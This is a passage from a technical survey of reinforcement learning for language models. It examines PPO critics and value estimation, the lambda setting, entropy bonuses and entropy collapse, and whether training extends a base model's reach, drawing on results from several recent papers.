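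Critics have generally stayed large. T1's critic, for example, has the same architecture as its policy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds that increasing model size helps critics more when they generate their estimates than when they output a number directly.

### Flat predictions

A warmed-up critic may predict which problems are hard but not which steps help to solve them. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, sampled 128 to 256 continuations from points along each response. The success rate often changed sharply between points, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat.

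One cause is that every token in a response has the same training target, the final reward R. For predictions v₁ to v_T with mean m, the critic's average loss on a response is

(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (m − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − m)².

The last term penalizes any variation within the response. Suppose the true value is 0.9 in the first half of a failed response and 0.1 in the second. A critic that predicts these values has a loss of 0.41, while one that predicts 0.5 throughout has a loss of 0.25. With enough responses from the same states, the true values would give the lowest average loss. But a long text almost never recurs, so the critic usually has just one outcome for each state.

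The paper's remedy, SP³O, applies the critic's loss at only three points in a response, at 30, 60 and 90 percent of its length, and adds a fourth near the end of very long responses. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6 to 45.6 percent with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 48.5 to 50.5 percent with an 8-billion-parameter one. The placement of the points matters as much as their small number, since using three random points gave 36.6 percent on the smaller model, below ordinary PPO.

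### Testing the direction of value changes

*TPPO* (Tracking-Value PPO; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with SP³O, tested the more basic question of whether a critic's predictions show if a stretch of reasoning helped or hurt. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO and, at each of five checkpoints, had the policy write eight responses to each of 64 training prompts. They marked nine points in every response, from 10 to 90 percent of its length, and sampled 128 continuations from each point to estimate the success rate. They then checked whether the critic's predicted change between neighboring points had the same sign as the change in the success rate.

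The critic was right 50.3 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 percent at the last, while a coin toss would be right half the time. In one response, the policy followed a correct step with the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution. The success rate fell by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

Such an error misplaces credit. At λ = 1, the advantages of two tokens in the same response differ only by the difference between the critic's predictions. If the answer turns out wrong, accurate values would give the tokens up to and including the false claim an advantage near −1, and the tokens after it about 0, because the predicted value would already have dropped. A critic whose predictions barely change over the response gives all these tokens about the same advantage.

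With 128 continuations and a success rate near one half, the measured change between two points has a standard error of about 0.06, so even a perfect critic would often seem wrong about small changes. But noise alone doesn't explain the result, because in a separate test with a frozen policy, a standard critic was right only 51.2 percent of the time on changes larger than one standard error.

### Value changes add up in log-odds

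The new critic relies on a property of rewards that are either 0 or 1. The value V of a state is then the probability of success from there. If token a takes state s to s′, then V(s′) is the probability of success given s and a. By Bayes' rule,

V(s′) = V(s) × Pr(a | s, success) / Pr(a | s),

1 − V(s′) = [1 − V(s)] × Pr(a | s, failure) / Pr(a | s).

Dividing the first line by the second cancels Pr(a | s) and leaves the odds of success, V/(1 − V). Taking logarithms gives

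log-odds of V(s′) − log-odds of V(s) = log[ Pr(a | s, success) / Pr(a | s, failure) ].

Each token therefore adds its own amount to the log-odds. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5, and the next token appears in 30 percent of the continuations that succeed and 10 percent of those that fail. The odds go from 1 to 3 and the value rises to 0.75. If the following token appears in 20 percent of successes and 40 percent of failures, the odds halve to 1.5 and the value falls to 0.6. The two tokens change the log-odds by +1.10 and −0.69.

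A standard critic predicts each value separately. TPPO's critic outputs one number f per position and adds them up:

V_t = σ( f₁ + f₂ + … + f_t ), where σ is the logistic function, which the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn log-odds into a probability.

The trainer fits these values to the final outcome with cross-entropy. Each f affects the prediction at its own position and all later ones, so its gradient is (1/T) Σ (V_t − R), summed over those positions. Positions therefore get different training signals from the same outcome.

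The derivation explains what the increments mean but doesn't show that this critic will be more accurate. Any sequence of values between 0 and 1 can be written as a series of changes in log-odds, so a standard critic could represent the same predictions. According to the paper, the learned increments need not match the true ratios.

### A small gain in accuracy and a large gain in score

To isolate the new design, the team froze the policy and trained both kinds of critic with the same cross-entropy loss. The table shows the results of that test and of full training with eight responses per prompt, where ordinary PPO used a squared-error loss. The scores are average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

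| | Standard critic | TPPO's critic |
|---|---|---|
| Direction correct, frozen policy | 50.7 | 52.7 |
| The same, larger changes only | 51.1 | 53.9 |
| Score, Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| Score, Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5 | 45.9 |

A two-point gap in accuracy could explain gains of 7.0 and 8.4 points in score, though it seems too small. The gap was wider during joint training, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints. Training also averages over millions of tokens, so a small edge can add up. And the test measures only direction, so a critic that catches a few very large drops and misses many small ones would barely improve on it, but would remove much of the noise from the advantages of tokens that come after a fatal mistake.

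The paper also reports that TPPO's advantages had the same sign as reference advantages, computed from the sampled continuations, 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because TPPO's predictions always lie between 0 and 1, so its advantage is positive after every success and negative after every failure. The reference advantage has the same sign unless all 128 continuations ended the way the original response did, in which case it is exactly zero and counts as a disagreement.

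Those settled points were more common in PPO's responses. At the last checkpoint, the success rate didn't change across 51 percent of PPO's intervals, compared with 32 percent of TPPO's. That 19-point difference nearly equals the 19.4-point gap in sign agreement, and the two figures are within 2 points at every other checkpoint. Most of the gap in sign agreement probably reflects how often the outcome was already settled, not how good the critics were.

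The ablations are also evidence against accuracy as the main explanation. Switching a standard critic from squared error to cross-entropy improved PPO's score but barely changed the critic's accuracy on the frozen policy (50.5 against 50.7). Training TPPO's running sum with squared error instead made performance deteriorate early. Part of the gain therefore comes from something other than better tracking, perhaps the bounded predictions.

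The PPO baseline may also have been weak. *TPPO* reports 37.5 for ordinary PPO on Qwen3-8B-Base and 45.9 for its own method. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* reports 48.5 for the same starting model on the same seven tests. The two studies used different training problems, so these scores can't be used to rank the methods, but the setup evidently matters as much as the critic.

To test the link directly, a researcher could train with values from sampled continuations, adding noise until their direction was correct 50.7 percent of the time in one run and 52.7 percent in another. If the scores differed by only a point or so, the improvement in *TPPO* would have to come from something other than this difference in accuracy.

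### Two readings of the λ = 1 result

Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) found that lowering λ reduced the reward, and took this as a sign that variance is already low with a pretrained policy. But a poor critic would produce the same result. If its predictions are barely better than chance at following a response, λ = 1 will give the best result however noisy the reward is.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found λ = 1 best when they tuned PPO on mathematics, but reducing variance by sampling more continuations still helped. Their method, VinePPO, uses only the value change across each step, which amounts to λ = 0 applied to whole steps, and beat PPO at λ = 1. Both findings favor the poor-critic explanation, but they come from mathematics with verifiable rewards, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues studied preference fine-tuning.

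VAPO suggests that a critic can learn something about progress. Under its formula, the reward reaches the first token of a 2,000-token response with a weight of 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two billionths, so the advantage estimates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic. A critic that knew nothing about progress could hardly have supported a score of 60. VAPO's critic may have been better than those in the later tests because its model was larger or because of the warm-up. But VAPO reports no run with the policy's λ set to 1, so its results show only that 0.95 is too low for long responses.

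An experiment that varied both λ and the accuracy of the values could separate the two explanations. One set of runs would use an ordinary critic, and another would estimate each value by averaging the returns of a hundred or more sampled continuations. Both sets would test λ at 0, 0.95 and 1. If the best λ dropped once the values were accurate, the critic was the problem. If λ = 1 still worked best with nearly exact values, variance was too low to matter. In preference fine-tuning, responses run to about 60 tokens, so sampling the continuations would take little enough compute to repeat the 2024 experiment this way.

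*TPPO* includes part of this design. Its critic outperformed the standard one at λ = 1, 0.95 and 0, with value changes computed over segments at λ = 0. But its critic got the direction right only slightly more than half the time, so the comparison can't show which λ would be best with accurate values.

### Critics that classify

When the reward is 0 or 1, the critic's value prediction is a probability, which suggests training the critic as a classifier. *Start Classifying* (2026) uses a method called HL-Gauss, which divides the range of values into 101 bins and has the critic output a probability for each. The training target is a narrow bell curve around the observed return, and the probability-weighted average of the bins gives the single value that PPO needs.

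The argument for the classifying critic is that it is better calibrated. On 2024 AIME problems, the squared-error critic predicted values that were too high for responses likely to fail, so failures got an average advantage of −0.60 and successes only +0.23. The classifying critic gave about −0.46 and +0.46. A calibrated critic's advantages average zero, so the two sizes should match only when half the responses succeed. A direct comparison with success rates from 256 continuations is better evidence. In that comparison, the classifying critic's Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast) was 19 percent lower.

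Average accuracy on five mathematics competitions rose from 15.9 to 18.7 percent with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 15.3 to 17.2 percent with a 4-billion-parameter one. A plain two-class critic scored 15.5 percent on the larger model, slightly below ordinary PPO, so classification alone doesn't explain the gain. Other teams report conflicting results for the two-class critic. It improved PPO in *TPPO*, but PPO with the same loss collapsed in *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

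### A critic that scores only the prompt

SPPO, or sequence-level PPO, treats the whole response as one action, as in a contextual bandit. Its critic predicts only the chance that the policy will solve the prompt, not a value for each token. Every token in the response gets the same advantage, R − V(prompt). RLOO and GRPO also give every token in a response the same advantage, but SPPO needs only one response per prompt.

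The SPPO paper adopted this design after finding that the usual critic could distinguish right answers from wrong ones only near the end of a response. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, SPPO averaged 58.1 percent on five mathematics tests, compared with 57.4 for GRPO with eight responses per prompt and 56.4 for PPO. The paper reports that SPPO matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast. Judging a problem's difficulty is evidently easier than judging a half-finished solution, since a critic with only 1.5 billion parameters did just as well, at 58.6, and cut memory use by 12.8 percent.

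In *TPPO*'s comparison with one response per prompt on Qwen3-8B-Base, SPPO, whose critic reads only the prompt, scored 37.3, while ordinary PPO, whose critic reads every token, scored 37.4. The ordinary critic was therefore probably doing little more than estimating each prompt's difficulty.

### The case for and against a critic

A group of sampled responses also provides an estimate of a prompt's difficulty without a second network. If the policy solves a prompt half the time, the variance of the advantage is 0.25 with a perfect prompt-level baseline and 0.25 × 8/7, or 0.286, with RLOO and eight responses. A perfect prompt-level critic would therefore remove only an eighth of RLOO's variance, and the developer would have to train a second large model, warm it up, set another learning rate and accept the risk of collapse. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) summarizes recent work by describing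 PPO's critic as often unnecessary for language models.

The table compares critic-free methods, ordinary PPO and each study's own critic. The tests differ between studies, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Study and model | Without a critic | Ordinary PPO | The study's own critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VAPO*, 32B | 50 | 5 | 60 |
| *SPPO*, 1.5B | 47.1 | 44.1 | 48.1 |
| *SPPO*, 7B | 57.4 | 56.4 | 58.1 |
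| *Start Classifying*, 7B | 16.0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, 4B | 39.3 | 37.6 | 45.6 |
| *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, 8B | 47.9 | 48.5 | 50.5 |
| *TPPO*, 4B | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| *TPPO*, 8B | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 |

Ordinary PPO beat the critic-free method in only one row, by 0.6 points. The improved critics won every time, but each was tested in the paper that proposed it, and such results don't always carry over. In the TPPO paper's experiments, a version of VAPO with VAPO's λ rule, looser clipping and extra loss on correct answers scored 32.0 and 37.6 on the two Qwen3 base models, below GRPO on both.

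The case for a critic is strongest when a developer can generate only one response per prompt. An agent may work on a task for hours, for example, and a group baseline would need several attempts at each task. TPPO lost little with one response per prompt, scoring 44.9 on the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 45.9 with eight. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, report that their critic matched or beat a group baseline with one response per prompt, on models from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Their method combines DPPO, which Qi and Zhou also worked on, with value predictions that can't leave the range of possible rewards.

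A critic can also help with long responses, where finding the step that ruined a solution among thousands of tokens requires value estimates within the response. A critic can provide these without VinePPO's extra sampling if it learns to follow the response. Giving it information that the policy doesn't have can make that easier. Because the critic is used only in training, it can read the reference answer or grading rubric, as in Qi, Zhou and Lee, or the full worked solution, as in *VASPO*.

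## Exploration from a policy that starts with low entropy

PPO's entropy bonus, c × (policy entropy), affects which responses the policy samples, whereas the critic evaluates responses after the policy has sampled them. The bonus slows the loss of entropy in a policy that starts out nearly uniform, but a pretrained language model already has low entropy when reinforcement learning begins.

### What the bonus pulls toward

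The entropy bonus is largest when every action is equally likely. In Atari, which has 18 actions, that means random play, which often gives a usable signal about which moves are good. A language model that chose uniformly among 32,000 tokens would produce gibberish, since 16 plausible tokens would together have 0.05 percent of the probability. The Llama model that Ahmadian and colleagues measured put more than 90 percent on its top 16 tokens.

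Write H for the entropy of the next-token distribution. Raising the logit of token b changes H at the rate

∂H/∂z(b) = π(b) [ −log π(b) − H ].

The matching formula for reward was π(b) [ r(b) − J ], so the bonus acts like an extra reward of −c log π(b) for choosing b. With c = 0.01, the value Schulman and colleagues used on Atari, a token with probability 0.9 gets an extra 0.001 and a one-in-a-million token gets 0.14, whether or not that token makes sense in context. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) blames this logarithm for amplifying "countless near-zero probabilities".

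If Q(a) is the expected final reward after token a, and c is the coefficient of the entropy bonus, the distribution that maximizes reward plus bonus gives each token a probability proportional to exp( Q(a)/c ). The reference penalty has the same solution when the reference model is a uniform distribution. In *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement*, Wen, Liao and colleagues (2024) note that soft actor-critic, a widely used control algorithm, keeps its policy close to the uniform distribution, and they replace that distribution with the original language model.

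The table shows how much probability the best policy would give to bad actions with c = 0.01. The game has 2 good actions out of 18, and the language model has 16 good tokens out of 32,000.

| Expected reward lost by one bad action | Bad actions' share, game | Bad tokens' share, language model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 52% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 93% |
| 0.10 | 0.04% | 8% |
| 0.20 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

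The game has eight bad actions for each good one, while text has about 2,000 bad tokens for each good one. The losses in the upper rows are realistic for text, because a model can often recover from one odd word. A real run would approach these shares slowly, since the logit of a rare token moves in proportion to its probability, but it would be pushed toward them from the first step.

*TRE* (2026) points out that a negligible increase in the probability of each invalid token becomes substantial when summed over a vocabulary of about 150,000. The chance of sampling at least one invalid token also grows with response length. If 0.1 percent of the probability goes to invalid tokens at every step, a 60-token response has a 94 percent chance of containing none, while an 8,000-token response has a 0.03 percent chance.

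### Trials of the bonus

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tried four entropy bonus coefficients in training with verifiable rewards. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely affected entropy, and 0.01, the value used for Atari, made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus.

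The workable range of entropy coefficients also varies between models. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) treats 0.005 as too high for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.001 as safe. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* shows a policy degrading to the uniform distribution at 0.05. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) cites mathematics experiments in which changing the coefficient did not affect validation accuracy.

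Jin and colleagues got better results by adjusting the coefficient during training. They measured the starting entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 prompts and used it as a floor. While entropy was below the floor, they raised the coefficient slightly at every step. While it was above, they switched the bonus off and lowered the coefficient that would apply when the bonus resumed. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the floor. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and passed that of plain GRPO, whose entropy collapsed and whose accuracy leveled off early. This is only one model, but it shows that the ordinary bonus can help when something keeps entropy from growing out of control.

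### Several samples and a few open positions

A policy with low entropy per token can still write many different responses, because the entropy of a response is the sum of the entropies along it. Wang and colleagues measured entropies above 0.672 nats for a fifth of Qwen3-8B's tokens, so the average was at least 0.13 nats. Over 5,000 tokens that adds up to at least 670 nats, as much uncertainty as a uniform choice among about 10^290 responses. A language model therefore explores by writing several responses to a prompt, which diverge at the few positions where more than one token is plausible.

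Wang and colleagues tested how much of the learning happens at high-entropy tokens. They trained three Qwen3 base models with the DAPO recipe and a verifiable reward, once with gradients from all tokens and once with gradients from only the 20 percent of tokens in each batch with the highest entropy. They measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | All tokens | Top 20 percent only | Increase in average response length, tokens |
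|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 1,486 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 2,876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 1,378 |

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80 percent of tokens made it much worse. For the two larger models, keeping 10 percent of tokens was slightly worse than keeping 20 percent, and keeping all of them was clearly worse.

Half of the tokens had entropy below 0.01 nats, and dropping them discards almost no gradient, which makes it less surprising that a fifth of the tokens is enough. For a choice between two tokens, the measure of gradient size used in the argument for REINFORCE, 1 minus the sum of squared probabilities, is about 0.003 at an entropy of 0.01 nats, compared with 0.48 at 0.67 nats. This does not explain the gains on the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that those came from better exploration, since average entropy was highest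 when they kept 20 percent of the tokens. The longer responses may also account for part of the improvement.

After training, mostly the same positions also had high entropy. The final 14-billion-parameter model and its base model shared 86.7 percent of the positions in the top 20 percent by entropy.

Follow-up work has mostly changed the rule for choosing tokens instead of repeating the experiment. *GMTS* (2026) selects tokens by the size of their gradients, which fits the calculation above. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) finds that tokens sampled at high-entropy positions are often improbable, and warns that emphasizing these tokens too much adds variance and can destabilize training. It combines entropy and probability in one index. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) selects tokens by attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the earlier text. Training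 on the selected tokens alone succeeded only with some random seeds, and the paper warns that responses can shrink or reasoning can become unstable even when the tokens carry useful signal.

### Why training removes entropy

*What Broke & Why* describes a feedback loop in which training raises the probability of whatever succeeded, which concentrates the policy's distribution. The more concentrated policy finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces a narrower set of behaviors.

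The formula for ∂H/∂z(b) shows when the loop operates. Adding up the effects of a small change Δz in every logit, and using the fact that the average of log π is −H, gives

change in H ≈ −Cov( log π(a), Δz(a) ), over tokens a drawn from the policy.

Entropy falls when training raises the logits of tokens that are already likely. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. An average policy-gradient step lowers entropy by 0.036 times the learning rate if the likely token is the good one, and raises it by the same amount if the unlikely token is. A pretrained policy usually prefers good tokens already, so training usually lowers its entropy. Consistent with this, Cui and colleagues found larger covariances on easy prompts than on hard ones.

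*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) checked the approximation on 44 intervals between checkpoints of Qwen2.5 models. The approximation predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of them, and its estimate of the size was usually close.

### Accuracy as a function of entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. They used neither an entropy bonus nor a reference penalty. Entropy dropped steeply and then crept toward zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then leveled off. On average, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Two fitted coefficients, a and b, were enough to link the two curves in each run:

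accuracy = −a exp(H) + b.

A policy with entropy H is as uncertain as one choosing among exp(H) equally likely options, so under the formula accuracy = b − a·exp(H), accuracy rises by a points for each option the policy gives up. Suppose a run scores 20 percent at an entropy of 0.4 and 35 percent at 0.1. Then a is 38.8 and b is 77.9, and accuracy at zero entropy would be b − a, or 39.1 percent. The run can gain only about four more points, however long it continues.

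When fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the curve also predicted their final accuracy to within about 0.5 points on mathematics and 1.9 on code. GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm all produced the same curve for the same model and data.

This doesn't show that the drop in entropy causes the gains, because two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often fit a simple curve. Cui and colleagues doubt that the relation is universal, since other teams saw different entropy patterns with other starting models or with data from other policies.

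In Jin and colleagues' adaptive run, accuracy kept improving while entropy stayed near its starting value, which breaks the relation between the two. A single curve also can't describe their results across benchmarks. The rank correlation between entropy and accuracy over training ranged from −0.15 to 0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks, but it was −0.89 on a coding benchmark and 0.63 on an instruction-following test, although the training data was only mathematics.

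### Entropy in failures and successes

Yu and colleagues explain such inconsistencies by splitting the entropy of a response according to its outcome. With p for the success rate,

H(response) = H(outcome) + p × H(response, given success) + (1 − p) × H(response, given failure).

Suppose the entropy is 300 nats among successful responses and 500 among failed ones. At a success rate of 50 percent, the total entropy is 400.7 nats. If training raises the success rate to 90 percent without changing the distribution within either group, the total falls by about a fifth, to 320.3 nats, although the policy can still succeed in all the same ways.

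In their experiments, failed responses had higher average token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models. The difference was clear in 10 of the 12 when they compared only responses to the same question. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) also finds that the highest-entropy tokens are more common in failed responses, so some of the variety a run loses as entropy falls is variety in its mistakes.

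The same study compared six training methods on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that their ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by accuracy. GTPO, a GRPO variant, had almost no entropy left a quarter of the way through training. It still solved 61.0 percent of a 500-problem mathematics test with the smaller model and 71.0 percent with the larger, compared with 63.8 and 71.8 percent for GRPO.

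GTPO fell behind GRPO when the model had many attempts. Its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers was right, was 85.6 and 89.6 percent at the two model sizes, against 93.0 for GRPO at both. GTPO also kept the fewest distinct solution strategies, according to labels that a model assigned and people audited. In Jin and colleagues' data, the correlation between entropy and pass@64 was positive on all five mathematics benchmarks, from 0.13 to 0.59. Collapse seems to reduce a model's breadth more than its accuracy on a single answer. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once, though, and their association between breadth and pass@64 is based on five or six methods per size.

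### Substitutes for the bonus

Most replacements act on selected tokens. Cui and colleagues score each sampled token by

(log π − batch average of log π) × (advantage − batch average of the advantage).

In one batch, the average token score was 0.003, while the top 0.02 percent of tokens averaged 5.65. Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens scoring between 1 and 5, amounting to 0.02 percent of all tokens, and removes their gradient. KL-Cov penalizes the highest-scoring tokens for moving away from the policy that generated the batch. The results below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

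| Model | GRPO | GRPO with clip-higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

Clip-Cov seems to mostly protect improbable tokens in failed responses from being made even less likely, because those tokens get the highest scores. If the average log-probability is −0.2, even a certain token is only 0.2 above it, so with an advantage of 1 it scores 0.2. A token with probability 0.01 in a failed response, with an advantage of −1, scores 4.4. Yu and colleagues also found that the extreme scores were concentrated in failed responses.

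In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the lower limit on the probability ratio reduced entropy and removing the upper limit raised it. Jin and colleagues saw the same when they loosened each limit separately, but they attribute entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages and adjust the weights of those tokens. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it more narrowly to tokens in correct responses that the model already predicts with high probability, and entropy rose when training skipped them. Removing the upper limit and changing how training treats particular tokens can both raise entropy, so neither result identifies a single cause.

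Other methods keep an entropy bonus but change how it is applied. AEnt, from *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, computes entropy over a reduced set of tokens with rescaled probabilities, so the bonus no longer pushes the policy toward unlikely tokens. It also adjusts the coefficient automatically. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage, so entropy affects how much credit a token gets.

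The evidence for any one substitute is still thin. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, with the 3-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov averaged 27.8 percent on five benchmarks, GRPO 24.4 and KL-Cov 23.4. With the 7-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov was best, at 35.7 against 31.7 for GRPO, and Clip-Cov broke down. Two of the benchmarks have 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either raises its score by 3.3 points.

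### Prompts that give no signal

With a group baseline, even a high-entropy policy learns nothing from a prompt if all the responses earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. Cui et al. and Wang et al. exclude such prompts from the update.

The chance of a mixed group depends on the success rate p. With eight responses it is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | Variance of the reward | Chance that eight responses are mixed |
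|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 8% |

A better baseline can't help, because the expected gradient itself shrinks. It equals the average of (R − J) ∇log π(y | x), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its length is at most

√(variance of R) × √(average squared length of ∇log π(y | x)).

The policy gradient is zero when the reward has no variance across the policy's samples. The starting policy therefore helps most on prompts it solves about half the time, and it provides almost no gradient on prompts it nearly always fails.

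Razin and colleagues turned this into a bound on training time in 2025. As Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, present the theorem, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance of the starting policy)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousandth as large, the minimum time is ten times as long. Razin and colleagues also found that GRPO training was slower in experiments with lower variance. The theorem gives only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

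Yang and colleagues respond by spreading the rewards within each group as far apart as the allowed range permits, while keeping their order and their average, weighted by the responses' probabilities. If four equally likely responses earn 1, 3, 4 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, the adjusted rewards are 0, 0, 6 and 10. The variance rises from 6.5 to 18, but the two worst responses now get the same reward. Yang and colleagues report faster training than with GRPO. They also suggest an indirect reason why GRPO works well with verifiable rewards, which is that rewards of 0 and 1 are already at the ends of their range.

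A run can get stuck when it loses its reward signal, as the Clip-Cov run did in Yu and colleagues' study. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, its accuracy fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent, and its responses ran to the length limit without a final answer. Nearly every response then failed, so most updates had no differences in reward to learn from, and the model never recovered.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model's reach

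A model that learns only from its own successes depends on what it could already write. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which concluded that training with verifiable rewards mainly makes the model better at finding solutions the base model could already reach, and can reduce the number of problems it solves when given many attempts.

Yu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B support this. The table shows percentages on the 500-problem test. EP-GRPO is another GRPO variant that uses entropy to adjust advantages.

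| | One attempt | At least one of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0 | 94.8 |
| GRPO | 71.8 | 93.0 |
| DAPO | 77.2 | 92.6 |
| KL-Cov | 68.6 | 94.0 |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2 | 94.8 |
| GTPO | 71.0 | 89.6 |

Accuracy on one attempt about doubled, but no method solved more problems in 64 attempts than the base model did. The base model already solved 94.8% of the problems in 64 attempts, which left little room for improvement. With the 3-billion-parameter model, four of the six methods beat the base model, by at most 0.8 points. Part of the gain on one attempt may come from learning to present the answer in the required form. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.0% and the 3-billion-parameter model 48.6%, a gap that is hard to explain by reasoning ability.

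Token-level evidence fits the same view, as Meng and colleagues found that training mostly reorders candidate tokens the model already ranked near the top. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Karan and Du that base models can already produce high-quality reasoning, and tries to elicit it by sampling alone.

Cui and colleagues agree that performance reaches a ceiling when entropy runs out, but they attribute this to the pretrained model's narrow distribution rather than to reinforcement learning itself, so keeping entropy up should raise the ceiling. With KL-Cov, their 32-billion-parameter model improved from 21.8 to 36.8 percent on the 2024 AIME and from 16.2 to 30.8 percent on the 2025 AIME. These gains in average accuracy are large, but they don't show that any newly solved problem had been out of the base model's reach, because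 that would require its success rate over many attempts. *Rebellious Student* provides stronger evidence, because its method promoted very improbable tokens on problems that the starting model usually failed, though that model may still have solved them occasionally.

The two sides also define reach differently. A softmax gives every response some probability, so strictly speaking the base model can produce any response. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, at least one of 64 attempts will succeed about 6 percent of the time, and at least one of 10,000 almost always will. Training that raises the success rate to one half therefore goes beyond the base model's reach if reach is measured with 64 attempts, but not if it is measured with 10,000.

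Training could also let a model solve problems that the base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts. Suppose a problem needs two unusual steps, and the base model takes each with probability 0.01, so it takes both about once in 10,000 attempts. If training on other problems raises each probability to 0.5, the model takes both steps a quarter of the time, even if it never sampled a solution to this problem during training. Whether shared weights transfer skills this well is disputed. One could test this by setting aside problems that the base model fails in 10,000 attempts, training on the rest, and counting how many of the held-out problems the trained model solves.

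### The aim and the term

PPO's aim of keeping a policy from settling too early applies to a pretrained policy at least as much as to a robot. The same feedback loop reduces entropy in both, and the pretrained policy starts with less. Training needs to preserve enough distinct ways of succeeding that sampling many attempts remains useful, and enough variation in reward that prompts keep providing a signal. It doesn't need to preserve average entropy, because a run can lose entropy from its failures without harm.

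PPO's entropy bonus does not carry over well to pretrained language policies. A fixed bonus treats every token in the vocabulary as equally worth trying, which was reasonable for 18 joystick actions but is wrong for text. The main reason not to discard the bonus is Jin and colleagues' success with an adaptive coefficient, which came from one model on one family of tasks. Penalizing divergence from the reference model, rather than from a uniform distribution, removes the pull toward nonsense. However, Cui and colleagues found that this penalty kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy, because it also discourages changes that would help.
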